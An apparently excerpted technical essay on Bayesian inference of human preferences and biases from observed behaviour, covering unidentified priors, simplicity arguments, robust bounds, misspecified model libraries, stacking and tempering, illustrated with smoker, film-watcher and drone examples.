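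The economic models described above avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations. Abbring and colleagues take the chances of each outcome from the data and assume that people know them. In a library of bias models, this is equivalent to giving the false-belief model a prior probability of zero.

Another theorem deals with a bias in how people experience outcomes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own unknown chance of success. The user keeps a probability distribution over each chance. In every round, they draw one value from each distribution, choose the option with the highest draw, and update on the result. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

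A biased user sometimes misperceives the result. They perceive a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate they experience is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove, by induction over rounds, that this user makes the same sequences of choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rates ν. If both users start with the same beliefs and have perceived the same results so far, they hold the same beliefs now and choose each option with the same probability. They are also equally likely to perceive a success next.

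Suppose the options are four kinds of music, and a success is a song that the listener actually enjoys. In one of the paper's simulations, the true success rates are 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent, with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15. The experienced rates are then 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent. The options rank in the same order, so an observer that takes the choices at face value would still play the right music. If instead u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the experienced rates are 70, 55, 50 and 62.5 per cent. The listener will then tend to settle on the music they enjoy least, just as an unbiased listener who liked that music best would.

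According to the theorem, a biased user in one environment behaves like an unbiased user in a different one. Biased and unbiased users in the same environment may still behave differently, and an observer that knew the true success rates could often tell them apart. In the music example, the success rates are the listener's tastes, which the observer is trying to learn, so it can't tell from behaviour alone whether taste or bias explains the listener's choices. If the success rates belong to machines that the observer can test, it can tell biased and unbiased users apart more easily.

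Biechy and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated records of each of the two kinds of user, with up to 800 choices per record. The classifiers were right half the time, no better than guessing. This only confirms the proof, since the simulated users followed the theorem's assumptions. An observer that also saw the results of the choices learned to separate the two kinds.

The proof covers a bias that stays the same whatever the user believes. Confirmation bias, however, depends on those beliefs, because a user who already expects an option to be good is more likely to overlook its failures. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer can detect this kind of bias from choices alone, but they show that an observer can expose it by intervening. In one set of simulations, 1,824 of 4,000 users with confirmation bias became stuck on an inferior option that succeeded half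 the time, and grew more and more certain that it was good.

The Bayes factor for the unchanging bias is always 1, so an observer that starts 90 per cent sure that the listener is unbiased will still be 90 per cent sure after a million songs.

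## How far the answer depends on the prior

We can learn how often the listener picks each kind of music from the songs they choose, but we can't learn whether they are biased, however many songs we observe. Behaviour can likewise change only part of any joint posterior.

### The part that behaviour cannot change

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, group hypotheses into classes whose members give the same probability to everything the observer could see. Let h be one combination of reward, bias model and parameters, and let C be its class. Then

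P(h | D) = P(C | D) × P(h | C)

The record D affects only the first factor. All members of a class have the same likelihood, so each member keeps the share of the class's probability that it had in the prior.

Suppose an observer watches someone who smokes on most days and considers three explanations. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Chance of smoking each day | Prior | After 10 days, 9 with smoking | After 100 days, 90 with smoking |
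|---|---|---|---|---|
| values smoking, noisily rational | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| values health, short-sighted | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| indifferent, chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The record soon rules out indifference, but the odds between valuing smoking and valuing health stay at the prior 9 to 1 however many days are observed. Under both hypotheses, the probability of smoking on a given day is 0.9 and the probability of not smoking is 0.1, so each day's observation multiplies the odds by 1.

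The observer has learned only that the person isn't indifferent, and the probabilities of both remaining explanations have grown by the same factor. The probability that the person values health still doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10, which an observer could mistake for further evidence about the person's values.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that a Bayesian can always analyse such a problem if the prior adds up to one, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data provide no information about some quantities. Here, one of those quantities is the odds between valuing smoking and valuing health, so the observer's answer about them depends on the prior.

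Model weights can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose that both bias models can produce any rate of smoking, depending on the person's desires and the strength of the bias. Before any observations, the noisily rational model treats every rate as equally likely, while the short-sighted model favours higher rates, with a prior density of 2q at rate q. If the odds start at 9 to 1 for noisy rationality, seeing the person smoke on nine days out of ten reduces them to 5.4 to 1. If the person keeps smoking on 90 per cent of days, the odds level off at 5 to 1, because the prior density at a rate of 0.9 is 1 under the noisily rational model and 1.8 under the short-sighted one.

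The weight of the short-sighted model has risen from 0.10 to 0.17, entirely because of the assumption that short-sighted people tend to smoke more. More generally, as Florens and Simoni describe, data can change beliefs about an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one.

### Explanations that almost tie

If two explanations make slightly different predictions, enough data will separate them, but that may be more than anyone can collect. Suppose the short-sighted explanation is right and the person smokes on 90 per cent of days. The observer starts out favouring noisy rationality by 9 to 1, and noisy rationality predicts a slightly different rate.

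| Rate predicted by the wrong explanation | Typical time until the odds are even |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 days |
| 0.88 | 3 years |
| 0.89 | 11 years |
| 0.90 | never |

Halving a small gap between the predictions makes the wait about four times as long. Over 11 years the person's tastes could easily change, and an error of one percentage point in the noise formula would be enough to mislead the observer. Abbring and colleagues found a similar near tie when they tried to separate present bias from ordinary discounting.

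*Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (2024), a paper on statistical models of the economy, warns that a prior the data never update can have a "non-diminishing impact". In a near tie, the prior's impact does diminish, but perhaps too slowly for an observer with a year of records to notice.

### Priors that are easy to overlook

A designer has to choose the prior probability of each bias model explicitly. Other choices can affect the answer as much, even though they don't look like judgements about bias.

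One is the width of the prior on a parameter. Suppose an observer compares a person who doesn't discount at all with a hyperbolic discounter whose k has a flat prior from 0 up to some limit. The record gives a best estimate for k of 0.03 per day, with a standard error of 0.01. Zero is three standard errors away, so a conventional significance test would reject it. The Bayes factor for discounting is

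e^4.5 × (0.01 × √(2π)) / limit ≈ 2.25 / limit

The first term, about 90, is how much better the best k fits than zero does. The rest is the Occam factor.

| Upper limit on k | Bayes factor for discounting | Probability that the person prefers studying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.30 |

The last column uses equal prior probabilities for the two models and two figures from the example of the student in the bar. The student prefers studying with probability 0.89 if they discount hyperbolically and 0.29 if they don't.

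An observer who already knew that the person discounts would estimate k at 0.03 in every row. The limit hardly affects that estimate, but it determines whether the observer concludes that the person discounts at all. This is Lindley's paradox. The statistician Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 that a Bayesian comparison can support a hypothesis that a significance test rejects. A designer who sets a very high limit to avoid prejudging k strongly biases the comparison against discounting.

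The prior on β can also change the answer. If both models use the same prior and the record constrains β equally well in each, the Occam factors for β cancel. If one model uses a uniform prior from 0 to 10 and the other a uniform prior from 0 to 100, the second model's Occam factor is ten times smaller.

The prior on the reward can also decide, unnoticed, between explanations that fit the behavior equally well. For example, the film-watcher's evenings fit a film worth nothing with γ = 0.4 exactly as well as a film worth 1 with γ = 0.9.

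Suppose the observer uses a reward prior that peaks at zero, with density proportional to exp(−|value| / 0.5). A value of 0 is then 7.4 times as probable as a value of 1. An observer who considered the two discount factors equally likely will conclude, by 7.4 to 1, that the person is impatient, even though the designer may have chosen this prior only to keep the rewards simple.

Leaving a model out of the library gives it a prior probability of zero. Without the short-sighted model, the observer becomes certain that the smoker values smoking. When the student's observer had only the Boltzmann model, that model gave each evening a low probability, which at least suggested that something was missing. There is no such sign with the smoker, because the remaining model predicts the smoking as well as the short-sighted model would.

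### Simplicity

Since behaviour can't supply the prior within a class, the designer has to find it elsewhere. An obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories make the same predictions, so little depends on the fact that physicists prefer the one without angels. The choice of theory matters more when a machine infers preferences, because it can determine whether the machine helps the smoker get cigarettes or quit.

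Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of them. A prior based on this measure typically halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. It does not single out the reasonable pair, for the following reason:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit the person's policy.
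2. A short instruction applies the planner to the reward, which produces the policy.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, such as the indifferent or the greedy one.
4. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c is the cost of the extra instructions.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. So the pair in which a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and plans perversely, is within c bits of the original pair.

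A few bits matter under this prior. If c is 10, the odds between a reward and its negative could be as high as about 1,000 to 1. But which of the two is more probable depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the string "00" encodes the reasonable pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions above are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

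These results show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, but they don't prove that the reasonable pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They can't prove it without a formal definition of "reasonable", and they think such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

They give three arguments for it. First, a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, much of this detail depends on judgements that the policy itself doesn't settle. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates it from desire.

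The case against a simplicity prior holds whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is false, the reasonable pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones, so the prior can't identify it with any confidence. If it is true, the prior favours the degenerate pairs, and a difference of 100 bits would make the odds against the reasonable pair about 10³⁰ to 1.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy it copies. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, while penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. A designer could require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue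 that this still allows combinations of them, such as one that treats a person as indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

A library excludes most of these oddities from the start, so the observer needs simplicity only to choose among the ordinary models that remain. Simplicity can still favor the wrong one. For example, the explanation that a smoker values smoking needs no parameter for short-sightedness, so it is simpler than the explanation that the smoker values health but is short-sighted.

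### Estimates from behavioural economics

A designer could base the prior on measurements of how strongly people in general discount future rewards, dislike losses or misjudge probabilities. This is reasonable if the measurements don't depend on assumptions about what people value.

Suppose someone who discounts hyperbolically at rate k is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 30 days. If the value of money is proportional to the amount, 1 + 30k must equal 2, so k is 0.033 per day. If value grows with the square root of the amount, 1 + 30k is 1.41, so k is 0.014. The same answer from the person gives estimates of the bias that differ by more than a factor of two. Both calculations also assume that the person enjoys the money on the day it arrives.

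Studies of risky choice make similar assumptions. Ho and Griffiths describe how researchers can use a neural network to find the utility function that best predicts people's choices between gambles. The data determine the shape of that function, but the researchers choose the formula it goes into. Expected utility theory, for example, assumes that people care only about the outcomes and weigh them by their true probabilities. Calling prospect theory's distorted weights a bias presupposes that people want the best average outcome, which might not be true of someone who enjoys the suspense of a long shot.

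The assumptions are more plausible in an experiment than in daily life. Nearly everyone prefers $110 to $100 if both arrive on the same day, so an experimenter who offers money knows more about the participants' rewards than an observer of smoking does. An estimate of k from such an experiment is useful evidence about how people treat delayed money. But to use it for the smoker, the designer has to assume that people discount health as they discount money. The designer can't test this assumption with the smoking record, because both kinds of smoker behave identically.

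Pooling data from more smokers doesn't help either. In a hierarchical model, the observer tries to estimate what share of smokers are short-sighted. If short-sighted smokers and the others both smoke on 90 per cent of days, the records of a thousand smokers are equally probable whatever the share is, so the posterior on the share equals its prior.

### Shared human judgement

Most people would say that a smoker who keeps trying to quit wants to be healthy and struggles with temptation. People often agree about such cases, and the designer could use their agreement as a prior.

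But people face the same ties as machines, so their agreement must come from shared normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and which actions count as mistakes. A survey can establish that people make these assumptions, but an observer who concludes that the smoker really values health must also assume that the people surveyed are right.

A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how much depends on these assumptions. Someone who tried heroin would probably act as if they wanted more, so an observer could infer that people want heroin and that avoiding it is an error. Nearly everyone would reject this conclusion, though it can fit the same behaviour as the ordinary account.

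Judgements also vary more than this example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. A prior based on human judgement therefore partly reflects the judges' culture and how they were asked.

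One response is to let each person decide what counts as a bias in their own case. The blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes starting from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and correcting them only for influences the person would disown, such as prejudice or procrastination. For a smoker who wishes they didn't smoke, the corrected preferences would favour health.

This replaces the designer's judgement with the person's, which seems an improvement, but it still assumes that a person's view of their desires should overrule the desires themselves. The post's examples show why this can go wrong. Most people would agree that an extra option they don't take shouldn't affect their choice among the others. Yet someone at a dinner may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and would take a different slice if the largest one weren't there. They would probably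 want to keep that habit, even though they endorse the principle. A machine could also influence what people disown by choosing which questions to ask them.

### Reporting a range of answers

If several priors are defensible, the observer can update each one and report how far the answers differ. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews such methods. A claim's lower and upper probabilities are its lowest and highest posterior probabilities across the set of priors.

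The table compares the student in the bar with the smoker, assuming that the smoker isn't indifferent. The prior probabilities of the hyperbolic model for the student and the short-sighted explanation for the smoker both range from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Evenings or days seen | Student prefers studying | Smoker values health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 to 0.996 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
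| 5 | 0.997 to 0.9999 | 0.01 to 0.5 |

Observers who start with very different priors agree about the student after five evenings, but they get no closer to agreeing about the smoker however long they watch. Reporting a single posterior would hide this difference, since a posterior of 0.9 can come from strong evidence or from a prior that was already 0.9.

### Bounds on what behaviour leaves open

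For quantities on a continuous scale, economists use the identified set, which contains every value that fits the true choice probabilities. In the film example, γ can be anything from 0 up to 1, so a film can be worth anything from −0.8 up to 1.2. Kline and Tamer (2016) note that this set is all the observer can learn about such a quantity from the data.

Reporting the answer under only one prior can make it look more precise than the data justify. With flat priors on γ and the film's value, and unlimited evenings, the middle 90 per cent of the posterior on the film's value runs from −0.7 to 1.1. If the prior on γ is instead flat between 0.85 and 0.95, the same interval runs from 0.91 to 1.09. Nearly all of the second interval's precision comes from the prior on γ.

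Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that in large samples the region of highest posterior density leaves out part of the estimated identified set. Classical confidence sets extend beyond the estimated set to allow for sampling error. Moon and Schorfheide recommend that researchers report the identified set and the prior over parameter values within it alongside the usual Bayesian interval.

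To estimate the identified set, the observer can start with the choice probabilities, which the data determine. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) describes how to find a credible range for these probabilities, then collect every value that fits any probability in the range. If the person goes to bed early on 69 evenings out of 100, a 95 per cent range for the rate is roughly 60 to 78 per cent, and the film could be worth anything from −1.3 to 1.6. With 10,000 evenings at the same rate, the range for the film's value shrinks to between −0.84 and 1.24. More data bring this range closer to the limits of −0.8 and 1.2, but never make it narrower than that.

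Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, turn this into a fully Bayesian procedure. They keep one prior on the quantities that the data can revise, here the choice probabilities, but allow every possible prior on how the probability spreads over the identified set. The observer then reports either the range of posterior means, about −0.8 to 1.2 for the film, or the lower and upper probabilities of a claim.

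After the 100 evenings, the claim that the person likes films at all has a lower probability of about 0 and an upper probability of about 1, so the observer knows almost nothing about whether it is true. The claim that a film is worth less than 1.5 has a lower probability of about 0.92. The observer can rely on the second claim without assuming anything about the person's impatience, but it still depends on the Boltzmann model, β = 1 and the value of being rested.

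Economists mostly use these bounds to study shocks to the economy. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that, in some applications, the bounds have shown that much of the apparent information in a standard posterior came from the prior. In the paper's own analysis of oil supply shocks, the robust ranges were close to the standard ones, so the prior made little difference. An observer of human behaviour could run the same check on each of its conclusions.

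Allowing every prior can be too cautious. For the smoker it gives a range from 0 to 1, which treats the view that the smoker certainly values health as no less plausible than any other. Giacomini and colleagues describe several compromises. One averages a model that gives a single answer with a model that gives a range. If the observer gives equal weight to a model in which γ is 0.9 and a model in which γ could be anything, the film's average value lies between 0.1 and 1.1. If both models can fit any rate of early nights equally well, observing the evenings won't change those weights.

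Another compromise mixes a preferred prior with a proportion ε of any other prior. If the observer's preferred probability that the smoker values health is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the mixed probability ranges from 0.08 to 0.28. If ε is 0.5, it ranges from 0.05 to 0.55. The designer has to choose ε by judgement, because the smoking record fits every value equally well.

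## When no model in the library is true

Even the most cautious bounds on the film's value assumed that the person follows the Boltzmann formula. The joint posterior similarly assumes that some model in the library produced the behaviour. If none did, the library is misspecified, which is almost certainly the case with real people.

### Three relations between a library and the truth

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a classification by the statisticians Bernardo and Smith, in which M stands for the list of models.

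| Case | Where the truth is | Example with human models |
|---|---|---|
| M-closed | in the list, though the observer doesn't know which entry it is | simulated people who follow one of the library's planners |
| M-complete | known, but not in the list because it is too slow to compute or too hard to explain | a detailed simulation of memory and attention that takes hours to run |
| M-open | not in the list, and nobody can write it down | a real person |

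Ordinary Bayesian model averaging suits the M-closed case. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior Predictive* (2024) notes that the usual software assumes this case and uses a non-informative prior over the models by default. Many of the tests described earlier were also M-closed, because the experimenters simulated people with a planner that the observer also had.

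When no model in the library is true, it is unclear what the prior P(m) means. An observer that knows every model is false can't sincerely give any of them a positive probability of being true, though it can still run the calculation and get weights that add up to one.

### The nearest model

Berk showed in 1966 where the calculation leads. As the record grows, the posterior concentrates on the candidates that are nearest to the truth, even if all of them are false. The measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a person who takes action a with probability p(a), and a model that predicts q(a), it is

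D = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

This is how much log-probability the model loses per choice, on average, compared with a model that has the right probabilities. It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose a person watches a film on 70 per cent of evenings and goes to bed early on the rest. The observer's library has two entries, with no adjustable parameters, and considers them equally likely. One is a noisily rational person who prefers films, and it predicts films on 60 per cent of evenings. The other is a short-sighted person who would rather be rested, and it predicts 80 per cent. The divergences are

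0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.4) = 0.0216

0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.8) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.0282

Each film multiplies the odds in favour of the first entry by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each early night by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The log odds grow by an average of about 0.0066 per evening, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 1,000 evenings the expected log odds are 6.6, or about 710 to 1, so the observer is almost certain of a model that is wrong by ten percentage points.

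If a model has adjustable parameters, they move towards the values that minimise its divergence, and the model is compared with the others at those values. For example, the first entry could match 70 per cent exactly if β were adjustable, but it would misfit again once the same β also had to account for weekends, holidays and evenings with noisy neighbours.

The posterior isn't guaranteed to concentrate on the nearest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple example in which it doesn't. About half of their simulated data points were scattered around a flat line and the rest lay exactly on it, but the candidate models assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was the nearest candidate and had a substantial prior probability. As the data grew, the posterior nevertheless moved to increasingly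 complicated models, which predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the scatter uniform, the problem disappeared.

A library that gives each person a single β could fail in a similar way if a person is careful on some days and careless on others. Grünwald and van Ommen say researchers still need to study whether such failures happen with real data.

### A good predictor with the wrong reward

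The divergence compares probabilities of actions, so it does not measure whether a model has the right reward. Suppose the film-watcher would rather be rested and is short-sighted, but less so than the second entry assumes. That entry has the right reward and the right kind of bias, but the first entry is closer to the behaviour, so the observer concludes that the person prefers films.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a more general version of this problem in a 2017 essay. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys the task predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but small errors in how it describes the person working towards the goal can bring its accuracy below 99 per cent.

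Suppose, for example, that the enjoyment model gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day. The goal model predicts more days off than the person takes, so it gives each of the person's actions a probability of 0.94. After 99 days of the boring task, the odds are about 170 to 1 in favour of enjoyment. On day 100 the person does something else, which has a probability of 0.01 under the enjoyment model and 0.94 under the goal model. This cuts the odds to 1.8 to 1, still in favour of the wrong reward.

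The mistake matters when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the enjoyment model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the task.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. On this view, the way a student reads, takes notes and revises shows that the student is preparing for something, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. They reply that such expectations have been wrong before. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word at the time treated text largely as a linear sequence. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100, but someone has to decide which predictions those are.

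Other parts of the model besides the planner can also be wrong. If the observer wrongly thinks a person can do something, it may infer that they prefer not to. If it doesn't allow for forgetting, it may conclude that someone who keeps resetting their passwords likes resetting them. Many available records also cover many different people only briefly, which makes long-term goals like the one on day 100 hard to see.

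### Extreme and unstable weights

The odds of 710 to 1 are for a record with exactly 700 films in 1,000 evenings. By chance, the number of films will often be 14 higher or lower. With 714 films, the odds are about 1,300 to 1 in favour of the other model.

The nearer model gets a weight above 99 per cent in about 57 per cent of the records this person might produce, and the farther model does so in about 21 per cent. The farther model has the larger weight in roughly a third of the records. That share falls to 1 per cent only after about 25,000 evenings, or almost 70 years.

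*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) studies what happens when two models are equally wrong. In its simplest case, a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The tosses don't favour either model overall, so a sensible observer might hope to give each a weight near 50 per cent. After 1,000 tosses, only 27 per cent of records leave both models with a weight between 1 and 99 per cent, and after a million tosses, fewer than 1 per cent do. In nearly every long record, the observer becomes almost certain of one model, and chance determines which one.

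If the first model predicts 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is nearer to the truth and will eventually receive nearly all the weight. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a weight above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of records. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This doesn't happen when both models err in the same direction. If they predict 0.4 and 0.42, the second reliably receives nearly all the weight.

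If the two models make the same predictions once their parameters have settled, the weight doesn't go to 0 or 1, but it still varies at random from one record to another, however long the records are. If the models also assume too little noise, weights near 0 and 1 become more common.

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods in biology often give an evolutionary tree a probability close to 100 per cent, then give similar support to a conflicting tree when the researcher changes the model or the set of species. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in economics and neuroscience. A well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy had given one version a weight of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 data sets made by resampling blocks of the original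 data. In 35 per cent of them, one version had a weight above 0.99, but five different versions reached that weight across the data sets.

In the neuroscience example, scans of 25 people seemed to show with certainty which of three brain regions first receives speech sounds. Some resamples of the same people supported a different region just as strongly.

Oelrich and colleagues worked out how much the Bayes factor between two linear regressions varies from sample to sample. It varies more when the models' best approximations to the truth are very different, when each model has many parameters that the other lacks, and when the models underestimate how variable the data are. A library of human bias models is likely to have all three problems. Its entries represent distinct kinds of error and have their own parameters, such as a discount strength or a set of beliefs.

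The library's models can also underestimate variability, because they usually treat choices as independent once the situation is known. If each of the film-watcher's moods lasts five evenings and leads to the same choice every evening, 1,000 evenings contain only 200 separate decisions. The model farther from the truth then leads in about 42 per cent of records instead of a third.

One remedy is to join the entries into a larger model with a continuous parameter between them, so that every candidate has close neighbours. Yao and colleagues consider this the ideal approach, but note that it can be hard to construct and compute. In the film example, the larger model could let short-sightedness vary smoothly, and would then include a person who prefers rest but watches films on 70 per cent of evenings. It might also include a film-lover who does the same, in which case the choice between them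 would depend on the prior.

### Stacking

Stacking keeps the separate models but changes what the weights are for. The observer looks for the mixture that predicts best, without asking which model is true. Yao and colleagues choose the weights w to maximise

Σ log( Σ w(m) × P(choice i | all the other choices, m) )

The outer sum runs over the recorded choices and the inner sum over the models. The weights are at least zero and add up to one. Leaving each choice out of the data used to predict it stops a flexible model from gaining weight by matching choices it was already fitted to.

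For the film-watcher, the best mixture gives half the weight to each model, because the average of 60 and 80 per cent is 70. Model averaging almost never produces this mixture in a long record, because it shifts the weight towards a single model. Stacking is also more stable, since with 714 films instead of 700, its weight on the first model falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

Exact stacking would require refitting every model for each omitted choice. Yao and colleagues avoid this by reweighting samples from the posterior for the full record. Samples that gave the omitted choice a high probability get less weight, and a smoothing step prevents a few samples from dominating. This adds little work for an observer who has stored the probability of every choice, because it requires no further planner runs.

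The mixture improves the prediction but doesn't correct the inferred reward. The person watches films on 70 per cent of evenings whether they prefer films or rest, so the stacking weights would be the same in either case. An assistant would therefore be wrong to read a weight of 0.5 on the film-lover as a 50 per cent chance that the person prefers films.

The observer could make stacking more relevant to the reward by leaving out whole situations instead of single choices. For example, it could fit the models to quiet evenings and choose the weights that best predict noisy ones. A model that predicts well only because it has absorbed a habit would then lose weight. This would still not separate two rewards that predict the same behaviour in every recorded situation.

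The theoretical support for stacking is also incomplete. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that, with enough data, stacking is the best Bayesian choice of prediction in the M-complete case. The proof doesn't extend to the M-open case, the one that applies to real people, although researchers have used stacking there with good results.

### Tempering and bagging

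A tempered posterior gives the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and at η = 0 the observer ignores the data. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which tests how well different values would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. In one of their regressions with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well, while the ordinary posterior overfitted. They also tried treating the equivalent setting as another unknown in the Bayesian model, but this didn't temper the posterior nearly enough.

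Bagged posteriors, which Huggins and Miller have studied, use resampling instead. The observer draws a new record of the same length from the old one, with replacement, so that some evenings appear twice and others not at all. It computes the posterior for the new record, repeats both steps many times and averages the posteriors. If small changes in the record reverse the conclusion, the average will be close to an even split.

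The table compares the methods on three records of 1,000 evenings. Each number is the weight on the model of a person who prefers films.

| Films in 1,000 evenings | Ordinary posterior | Tempered, η = 0.1 | Bagged | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686 | 1.000 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 700 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 714 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Tempering and bagging both replace near-certainty with more reasonable doubt, which helps an assistant that would otherwise act on a wrong reward with complete confidence. But neither method changes which model is nearest. With η fixed at 0.1, the tempered odds after 10,000 evenings are typically 710 to 1, the same as the ordinary posterior reaches after 1,000. The bagged weight on the nearer model typically rises to 0.93 after 10,000 evenings and to almost 1 after 100,000. If the nearest model has the wrong reward, both methods only delay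 the observer's certainty in that reward.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the nearest model is worth finding when the candidate with the smallest divergence is also the best for another task. In linear regression, for example, it also gives the smallest squared error. Tempering helped in their experiments because it brought the posterior back to that candidate. No similar result connects the smallest divergence to the most accurate reward. The closest is Hong and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the reward error from one wrong model, but it assumes that the model is nearly right and that the reward has a single best fit.

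### Checking the fit

Model weights are relative, so they can't reveal that every model is bad. In a predictive check, the observer simulates new records from a fitted model and sees whether the real record looks like one of them.

The film-lover model had a weight of 0.999 after 700 films in 1,000 evenings. Records simulated from it contain about 600 films, rarely over 30 more or fewer, so the real count is more than six standard deviations too high. Records simulated from the other model contain about 800 films, which makes the real count almost eight standard deviations too low. Comparing the counts shows that both models are wrong, even though the weight of 0.999 suggests that the film-lover model is right.

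The designer has to choose which features of behaviour to compare. A model with an adjustable β could pass the test on the total number of films but fail a test on their order, for instance if the person watches films for a week and then stops for a week. For inferring rewards, the most useful comparisons are of behaviour that different desires would explain differently, such as how often someone sets out for the library and ends up in a bar.

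A failed check can prompt the designer to add a better model to the library, though it doesn't correct the reward. Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model with the wrong reward can also pass. The smoker who values smoking and the short-sighted smoker who values health both smoke on 90 per cent of days, so both models would pass every check on the smoking record.

### Noise as a warning

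A designer can build a warning into the library by adding a model of someone who acts almost at random. If that model gains posterior weight, perhaps none of the others fits.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone's software models the person as walking directly towards a known goal, with Boltzmann noise. It treats β as a measure of how well this model currently describes the person, rather than how rational the person is. The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every movement. It also lets them drift back towards equality, so recent steps count more than old ones.

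If someone walks around spilt coffee that the drone doesn't know about, the detour is improbable under a high β. Low values of β gain weight, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone leaves the person more room. It rejects any plan with an estimated collision risk above 1 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with a fixed β of 10, at which the drone relies on the model, and a fixed β of 0.05, at which it hardly uses the model.

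| Situation | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| model is complete | similar for all three methods | little lost by adapting |
| unknown spill on the floor | generally larger with the adaptive β | shorter with the adaptive β |
| one unknown goal | similar for all three methods | several seconds shorter with the adaptive β |

These results are about avoiding collisions. A low β is enough for that, but it doesn't show where the person is going. In the main examples the software is given the person's goal, and in the others it chooses among known goals. When someone walks to a goal it wasn't given, the software detects that its model has failed but doesn't identify the new goal.

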